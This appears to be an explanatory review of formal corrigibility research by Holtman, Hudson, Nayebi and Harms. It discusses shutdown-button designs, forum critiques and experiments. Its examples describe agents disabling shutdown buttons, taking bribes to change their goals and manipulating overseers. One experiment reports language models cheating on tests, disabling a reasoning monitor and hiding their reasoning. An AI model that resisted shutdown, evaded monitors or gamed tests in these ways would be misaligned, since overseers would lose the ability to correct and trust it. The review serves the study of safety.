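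Like f_c, the method makes the agent plan as if updates would never change its goal, and it shares several of f_c's weaknesses. The transformed agent would also disable the button for a gain of a tenth of a car, so Hudson asks designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. Refusing an update must also have no consequences. In Holtman's second toy world, where people wreck the petrol line of any agent that ignores them, the transformed agent lobbies for the same reason as Holtman's agent.

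The transformed agent is easier to bribe than Holtman's. Under Hudson's definitions, the forecast is that a future agent will pursue the original goal whether it has the transformed goal or the plain original one. If the Cat offers one free petrol car for replacing the transformed goal with the plain one, accepting is therefore worth 22 + 0.9 × 200 = 202 and declining is worth 200, so the agent accepts. Holtman's agent refused four cars. After the swap, the agent would refuse every update. By a separate theorem, the transformed agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal, but this only means that it never gains from the change itself, and here the gain comes from the car.

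An extended version of the method covers successors by letting the agent refuse updates to its helpers as well and by subtracting a penalty for any action that creates an agent without this kind of corrigibility. The penalty is larger than any difference in forecasts, so it would also stop the agent from taking the Cat's bribe if the designers had listed that action. But the theorem assumes a list of such actions, and Hudson offers only an approximation for the near future, namely actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The method therefore answers Holtman's question about how myopia passes to successors only for the actions that someone has listed.

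### From the formula to a trained network

A network can learn the forecast Q from experience. Many training methods already pair the part of the network that chooses actions with a critic, a part that predicts future reward. Hudson has the critic predict the reward after a refusal and uses that prediction as the training signal. The designers need no model of the world, whereas f_c requires the value that an agent with a different goal could achieve.

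The critic's question to Holtman applies here too, since the trained network may not have the transformed goal. Hudson says nobody can be certain what changes inside a network, but considers it reasonable to assume that networks are myopic by default and would have to be trained to have long-term goals. Even if the network pursues no goal, the training signal always rewards accepting an update more than refusing it.

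The experiments test this on a small scale. In a grid world, an agent must cross two tiles, each of which shuts it down with a probability of 90% unless it has pressed a button that disables the tile. The agent should accept the signal from one tile, which belongs to the designated channel, and disable the other. Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the signal came, and no other agent did so in more than 10%. An agent that could not refuse shutdown pressed the button for the designated tile in 63% of runs, which the second desideratum forbids. When that tile was switched off from the start, the transformed agent reached its target every time.

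In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for every fruit it picked. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe ones. The transformed agent accepted 95 to 98% of updates, while an agent given ordinary training accepted about 5%. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

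The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt told them to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it noticed. The results, averaged over the models, were as follows:

| | Goal: pass the tests, avoid the monitor | Same goal, with the option to disable the monitor | Transformed goal, with the same option |
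|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% (not possible) | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The drop from 73% to 1% is large, but it is weak evidence about incentives. The transformed goal included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". Models that follow instructions would therefore leave the monitor alone, whatever their goals. Nobody trained these models on the transformed reward, and Hudson leaves that test to future work.

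In the lay summary for *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026), Hudson writes that until now there was no reliable way to construct goals that allow updates without hurting performance. The paper discusses Holtman's work in one sentence, citing his July 2020 paper and saying that his correction term requires a world model that leaves out the agent or the shutdown signals. This is partly right for the 2020 paper, where he kept the container reward function outside the world model but included the signals. It does not fit his 2019 model, which contains the agent's reward function and therefore needs C1.

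### Five ranked terms

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from a bound on learning errors, which Holtman's theorem lacks. Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, models an assistant that can act at once and bypass the off switch, shut itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the assistant off. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five terms:

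| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise negative |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | 0 if the action leaves other goals as attainable as before, down to −1 |
| Task | Between −B and B |

The weights decrease down the table by enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference. If B is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is also 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are large enough. By Nayebi's estimate, waiting then scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if the assistant lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. Acting at once scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The assistant therefore always waits, and a human has to approve every action, whereas Holtman's agent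 works on its own until someone presses the button.

For a learned utility, Nayebi bounds the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact. With these weights, the bound for a single round is 2.33 × (planning error + 4 × model error). If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 12%. The abstract describes the model error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible situations, so the bound doesn't cover a network that is accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare case.

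Over many rounds, the guarantee applies only to agents that give little weight to later rounds. Each safety term must outweigh the competing terms by more than everything the assistant could gain or lose in later rounds. With the weights above and a discount factor of 0.9, later rounds could change the total by as much as 360, but the margins are only 1, 3 and 1. Nayebi says suitable weights exist only for discount factors below 1/3 at best, and otherwise recommends clipping the rewards.

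The limit seems to be stricter than that, allowing only discount factors below 1/9. The margin for low impact is at most the fourth weight, while the stakes in later rounds include all the weights, which together exceed four times the fourth. The bound also grows quickly with time. At a discount factor of 0.05, it multiplies the errors by 168,421 after just five rounds. Nayebi's further guarantee, that the human benefits on balance over many rounds, requires zero errors and the best possible task outcome in every safe situation.

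These theorems also assume something like C1, since they keep the five terms fixed. Nayebi would build these terms in permanently and have every helper inherit them unchanged. The February 2026 workshop version adds a penalty for any action that changes the assistant's values, much like the 10,000 that Holtman subtracts.

Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an assistant will ever misbehave if an attacker has already overwritten its values. Such an agent could run an arbitrary computer program and misbehave only if the program stops, and no procedure can predict whether every program will stop. Over a limited number of steps, a checker can simulate the agent repeatedly and estimate how often it fails. But the checker in the proof classifies an agent as safe if its estimated failure rate is below one quarter, so an agent that failed in a tenth of the runs would usually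 pass.

Holtman's approach appears to escape an impossibility result found in both versions of Nayebi's paper, neither of which cites Holtman. The result is that no agent maximizing a single stream of rewards can meet all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues in every world where shutdown always earns 0 and the agent can rewire itself to receive a higher reward forever. Holtman's correction removes the first condition by giving the agent a reward when the shutdown button is pressed. His agent would also see no gain in rewiring itself, because it judges the change by its current reward function.

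The 2025 version proposes measurements for learning each of the five terms in current language models, such as the probability that the model produces a stop signal. The workshop version says that its results are not a "turn-key solution" for such models, and neither version reports an experiment.

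## What critics and the author say was achieved

Much of the public criticism of Holtman's work consists of forum comments by people who had read only part of it. Few dispute the theorem. Some object to how he describes it, some object to the conditions under which it holds, and some doubt that an agent meeting all six desiderata would be corrigible in the sense that matters.

### What the abstract promises

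In 2021, Holtman posted an overview of the different meanings of corrigibility on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that researchers had developed designs that provably meet more of the 2015 desiderata than the original design did, and linked to an example. Yudkowsky, one of the 2015 authors, replied that he hadn't yet looked at the paper and would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims in its abstract. He called these "very large claims" and told readers not to take them at face value without a lot of careful checking, but he didn't say which ones he doubted.

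Turner, who had read about six pages, responded more specifically to Holtman's claim that he constructs a corrigibility safety layer for utility-maximizing AGI agents and proves it correct. Turner considered what the claim would mean for AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and cannot be built exactly. If the claim were true, he wrote, he could give AIXI any utility function, and the layer would guarantee that AIXI never tried to stop people from deactivating it but still did something non-trivial for its goal. He wrote that this would be "an absolute breakthrough".

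Turner suspected a much narrower result, that the agent is indifferent to the button press when its designers already know the environment and can point to that event in the agent's model of the world. In his view, Holtman wrote "an agent is corrigible" when he meant that it satisfies a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behavior in certain situations. To avoid this confusion in his own research, Turner writes "POWER" for the quantity he has defined and "power" for the everyday idea.

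Holtman answered that this reading was "broadly correct". He had used "corrigible" both informally and as shorthand for the six desiderata, which he considered normal in mathematical writing. He added that in the abstract he had claimed a proof only for "a large set of non-hostile universes". He thought his critics expected mathematics to reduce the risk from AGI to zero, which nobody can do. He was offering techniques that leave a low but non-zero risk when designers wrap them around a well-tested system.

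Turner suggested reading the abstract as if it contained the words "significantly increases the probability that", and Holtman agreed that this was what he meant. Turner conceded that he was judging only the abstract and would need to read further to assess the paper's contributions. He didn't withdraw his complaint that the abstract reads as a claim about how safe advanced agents will be after deployment, which is more than a theorem can establish.

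Turner has the better case on the wording. The theorem allows no margin for error, so any world with even a tiny risk of a flipped bit in the stored reward function falls outside the "large set", and ours almost certainly does. The softer version that both men accepted therefore needs a further argument about worlds that almost meet the constraints.

AIXI would also fail Turner's test. Holtman conceded that AIXI can make prediction mistakes that his own agent, by definition, can't make, and that these mistakes can weaken the layer. Even with perfect predictions, the layer would not stop an agent from locking the factory gates against thieves and so keeping people away from the button.

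### A rock falls on the button

Turner's technical objection was that nobody knows how to pick out particular things robustly in an agent's model of the world. He asked how AIXI, if its off switch were a channel carrying a 0 or a 1 at each time step, could distinguish the worlds in which a person presses the button from those in which a rock falls on it.

Holtman replied that his agent doesn't need to distinguish a person pressing the stop button from a rock pressing it, because any press is supposed to stop the agent. He didn't trust a learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every possible emergency. If it mistook a person for a rock, the agent would keep running when people needed it to stop. He preferred to accept an occasional accidental stop, which he expected to cause some inconvenience.

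This answers the question about the button, but the inconvenience could be large. Suppose that in the endless factory a loose rock will hit the button after the current step unless the agent wedges the rock in place, which takes as much work as building one petrol car. Nobody intends to press the button.

| Action | Baseline agent | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge the rock | 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198 | 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198 |
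| Let it fall | 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110 | 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200 |

The baseline agent saves the button from the rock for the same reason it would guard the button against its owners. The corrected agent lets the rock fall, and the owners get electric cars they didn't want. An R_S agent would then resist any attempt to restore the petrol goal, but with the input terminal the owners could send that goal again. An accidental press therefore does much less harm in the 2020 design, or in any design where R_S makes the agent switch off and wait.

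Holtman acknowledges in a 2021 overview that a perfectly corrigible agent does not resist a press of its stop button, even though an agent would be safer if it resisted accidental presses to a limited extent.

Turner meant the rock as one example of a general difficulty, and his point applies more strongly to the rest of the reward function. The correction needs only the bit from the button sensor, but R_N and R_S refer to cars, which the agent must also find in its model. Holtman said that designers routinely make existing AI systems recognize simple binary signals such as stop buttons. Turner accepted this for existing systems but doubted that it would carry over to AGI, which he expected to be much messier than AIXI. Neither discussed cars, and Holtman's paper sets aside the problem of objects that only look like cars.

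### Keeping the agent inside the factory

For learned models that nobody can inspect, Holtman proposed testing the agent under certain conditions and then keeping it under those conditions. Turner thought this would not happen with AGI. He thought people might not survive the tests, and he asked whether keeping the conditions the same meant "pausing the world forever".

Holtman replied with the example of an AGI that runs a paperclip factory. Its owners have to keep the agent inside and keep intruders and radically new technology outside. It would help to have walls that the agent can't breach with the resources it has, overseers who aren't afraid to use a kill switch, automatic safety interlocks, and penalty terms that make the agent less likely to want to leave. None of these is certain to work, and the aim is to reduce the chance of failure. Holtman, who had worked in safety engineering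 for physical systems, said that people in that field make progress this way.

The engineering approach is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the purpose of the correction function, which Holtman designed for agents that no fixed set of barriers can contain. If that layer is reliable only while barriers keep the agent under familiar conditions, it can't take over when those barriers fail. It could still make the barriers easier to maintain, since an agent that is indifferent to its kill switch has one less reason to work against them.

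Holtman also excluded AGIs that rebuild their whole reasoning system and may come to describe the world in entirely new concepts, so that their old goals no longer refer to anything clear. Turner's objection is hardest to answer for these agents, and Holtman advised against building them without massive breakthroughs. This exclusion considerably narrows what "arbitrarily advanced" covers in his abstract.

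### Corrigible in which sense?

In 2019, Holtman assumed that readers in AI safety would take "corrigibility" to mean the list in the 2015 paper. By the end of that year he had found that the word's meaning was "all over the place", and he later avoided it where he could.

Soares and colleagues held that an agent failing any desideratum on their 2015 list is definitely not corrigible, but that an agent might meet all of them and still fall short. Holtman's second toy world shows that this can happen. The agent there provably meets all six, but people get their electric cars from it late.

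In a 2019 forum discussion, Holtman distinguished two kinds of corrigibility. **Button corrigibility**, the subject of the 2015 paper and of his own, is indifference to a special act, such as a button press, that changes the agent's goal. **Preference-learner corrigibility** is closer to what alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in a 2017 essay. Christiano's agent learns what people want and, if its goals are benign, helps them correct it.

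If the factory's owners begin to prefer electric cars, an agent of Christiano's kind should notice and ask whether they want to switch. Holtman's agent keeps making petrol cars until the button is pressed, then switches without argument. However, Holtman notes that an agent could help people clarify their goals and still absolutely resist any change to its own.

He considers the two kinds independent and wants both in one agent. The main worry with a learner is that it will acquire values that diverge catastrophically from human ones, while the button guards against manipulation. In his 2021 overview, he sketches a way to combine them. One group of people gives the agent feedback, which becomes its reward. A second group never talks to the first but watches both it and the agent, and can press an emergency stop button if the agent seems to have gained influence over the first group. The agent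 has no direct incentive to manipulate the second group. However, the arrangement depends on the second group noticing the manipulation in time, and the agent could still influence them for reasons unrelated to the button.

The distinction explains some of the criticism. In 2019, a critic who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* questioned Holtman. The critic thought that corrections like f_c were unlikely to scale to "what I eventually want out of corrigibility", and linked to Christiano's account. Holtman replied that his paper was about buttons, and that the critic was looking in it for a mechanism that improves learning about human values.

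Turner pointed to another aim, which Yudkowsky calls the hard problem of corrigibility. It is to build an agent that regards itself as unfinished and possibly mistaken, and defers to outside correction for that reason. Yudkowsky thought the solution might resemble humility or philosophical uncertainty, and Turner wrote that he didn't know how to begin formalizing it. Holtman said he didn't either, which is why he had formalized indifference instead. His agent never doubts its reward function and accepts correction only because the correction term makes up for any loss.

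### Can the agent be both corrigible and capable?

In late 2022, the AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for research on corrigibility. Holtman welcomed the attention because almost nobody was working on the problem, though he thought it strange that the contest began with 500-word essays judged by students. He divided corrigibility into a technical and a policy problem, and said the technical problem was "mostly solved by now, even for AGI".

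One skeptical reader argued that a system that only reproduces patterns from human knowledge couldn't solve quantum gravity on request. He said an AI has to search for ways of reaching a target to go beyond human abilities, and that this kind of goal pursuit makes correction difficult. He expected Holtman's solutions to give either corrigible agents that couldn't do impressive new things, or agents that could do them and "might still kill us all". He hadn't yet read the papers and said he might be wrong.

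Holtman's theorem shows that, until someone presses the button, the corrected agent acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is R′_N. The correction therefore doesn't limit the search that the skeptic considers essential, and an R_N agent that could solve quantum gravity would still solve it with f_c attached. But the theorem also supports the skeptic's second worry, because if the R′_N agent's best plan is dangerous, the corrected agent follows that plan too until the button is pressed.

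Holtman agreed that useful AI needs some form of optimization. He recommended his 2021 work on counterfactual planning, in which the agent chooses the best plan for an edited model of the world and carries it out in the real one. He thought such an agent could count as non-consequentialist, since it doesn't judge its actions by their consequences in the real world. The skeptic also asked how much extra work corrigibility would require. Holtman estimated little or none for current systems, provided that developers avoid certain reinforcement learning methods. He guessed that future AGI would also require little, but called the question open to speculation.

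A second reader, who had finished less than half of the 2019 paper, thought it solved a toy problem. The reader wrote that this would still be a big deal if Holtman had solved the version that MIRI failed to solve. But the reader saw the difficult part of alignment as how training shapes a model, and considered "mostly solved" misleading for anyone who wanted to know how to make a real AGI corrigible. Holtman remained optimistic. He said that people can only speculate about the difficulty until an AGI exists, and that he expected regulators to ban certain dangerous designs. That expectation is about policy, so it doesn't support the claim that the technical problem is mostly solved.

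The second reader believed that MIRI had proved impossibility results about corrigibility. Holtman correctly replied that MIRI's 2015 paper had proved only that one approach fails. He also complained that the paper had started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher writing independently of the institute, argues in *0. CAST* (2024) that developers should train an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, rather than add corrigibility to an agent that wants something else. He thinks obedience, caution and openness to shutdown all follow from a single simple property, a certain relationship between the agent and the people it answers to. Such an agent would rebuild a broken stop button and point out its own flaws.

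The bibliography of the series lists Holtman among writers whose work Harms had at least skimmed. In his literature review, Harms criticizes the 2015 paper. He calls utility indifference a dead end for corrigibility because the normal goal and the shutdown goal both concern the state of the world and leave out the agent's relationship with its programmers. The same criticism applies to Holtman's R_N and R_S.

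Harms also objects to agents that plan for imaginary worlds. In January 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed an AI made of two sub-agents that must agree on every action. One acts as though the shutdown button will stay unpressed whatever happens, and the other as though it will be pressed whatever happens. Harms thought this approach had a rotten foundation. Elsewhere in the review, he predicted that a superintelligence optimizing for a counterfactual would cause chaos in the parts of reality it neglected.

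Holtman's agent with only f_c lets its electric line fail, which is a small example of this. The penalty g_c fixed that particular neglect because Holtman knew to look for it. Harms's criticism therefore has some merit, although it doesn't affect what Holtman proved.

In a 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms argued that it is fragile to give an agent both corrigibility and a useful goal, such as curing cancer, because the useful goal creates drives that work against correction. The correction function is meant to cancel those drives. It succeeds in the basic factory but not in Holtman's second toy world.

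Harms's alternative has less formal support than Holtman's design. Harms first claimed that his mathematical measure of corrigibility gave a better solution to the stop-button problem than any he had seen, but he later added a note that the formalism had "failed catastrophically". In November 2025 he published a list of serious flaws in the program, including the hope that it could succeed without a theoretical foundation. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) had already proposed corrigibility as an objective for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Harms considers the whole approach extremely dangerous and would prefer to slow AI development. He also warns that an AI with this goal would serve bad masters as readily as good ones.

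### "Holtman's neglected result"

By the time people on the forum began calling the 2019 paper "Holtman's neglected result", Holtman was working on European AI policy and no longer followed their discussions. The name amused him. He couldn't fully blame people for neglecting a paper "full of a lot of dense math", but he was more upset that they had neglected two later papers that present the same results more accessibly. He now advises people to start with the one on counterfactual planning and perhaps never read the 2019 paper.

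He also blames the neglect on the culture of the field. When he asked people why they believed that nobody knows how to build corrigible agents, they usually answered "because MIRI", and turned out to have only heard about MIRI's technical papers. He added that a critic can always break a safety design by inventing an environment where it fails, and then conclude that the real problem remains unsolved. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites the Weasel against him, but a weaker one to someone who points to the button that the agent disables for a tenth of a car, because that failure occurs in a world that meets his constraints.

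Later formal work, including Hudson's, has hardly engaged with Holtman's paper. Nayebi claims the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", but that is a different setting from Holtman's, so their claims don't conflict. Nobody appears to have published a full independent check of Holtman's proof or a second implementation of his simulator. Harms told Wiblin that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

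Besides the question of what an agent should do after a successful attack, Holtman raised a problem of interpretation. In the 2021 discussion, he said his main question about the mathematics was how to map the model and constraints C1 to C3 onto things he could or should build. He compared this to modern physics, where the equations work even though they clash with people's intuitions. Physicists can test their equations with experiments, but nobody has yet tested Holtman's constraints on a physical agent.

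He thinks the larger open problem is the policy question of how to make companies use corrigibility methods even if this lowers their profits or the people in charge are careless. He suggests taxes, fines, the threat of jail, and possibly controls on the supply of computer chips, so that operating a badly aligned AI always costs a company more than operating a mostly aligned one.
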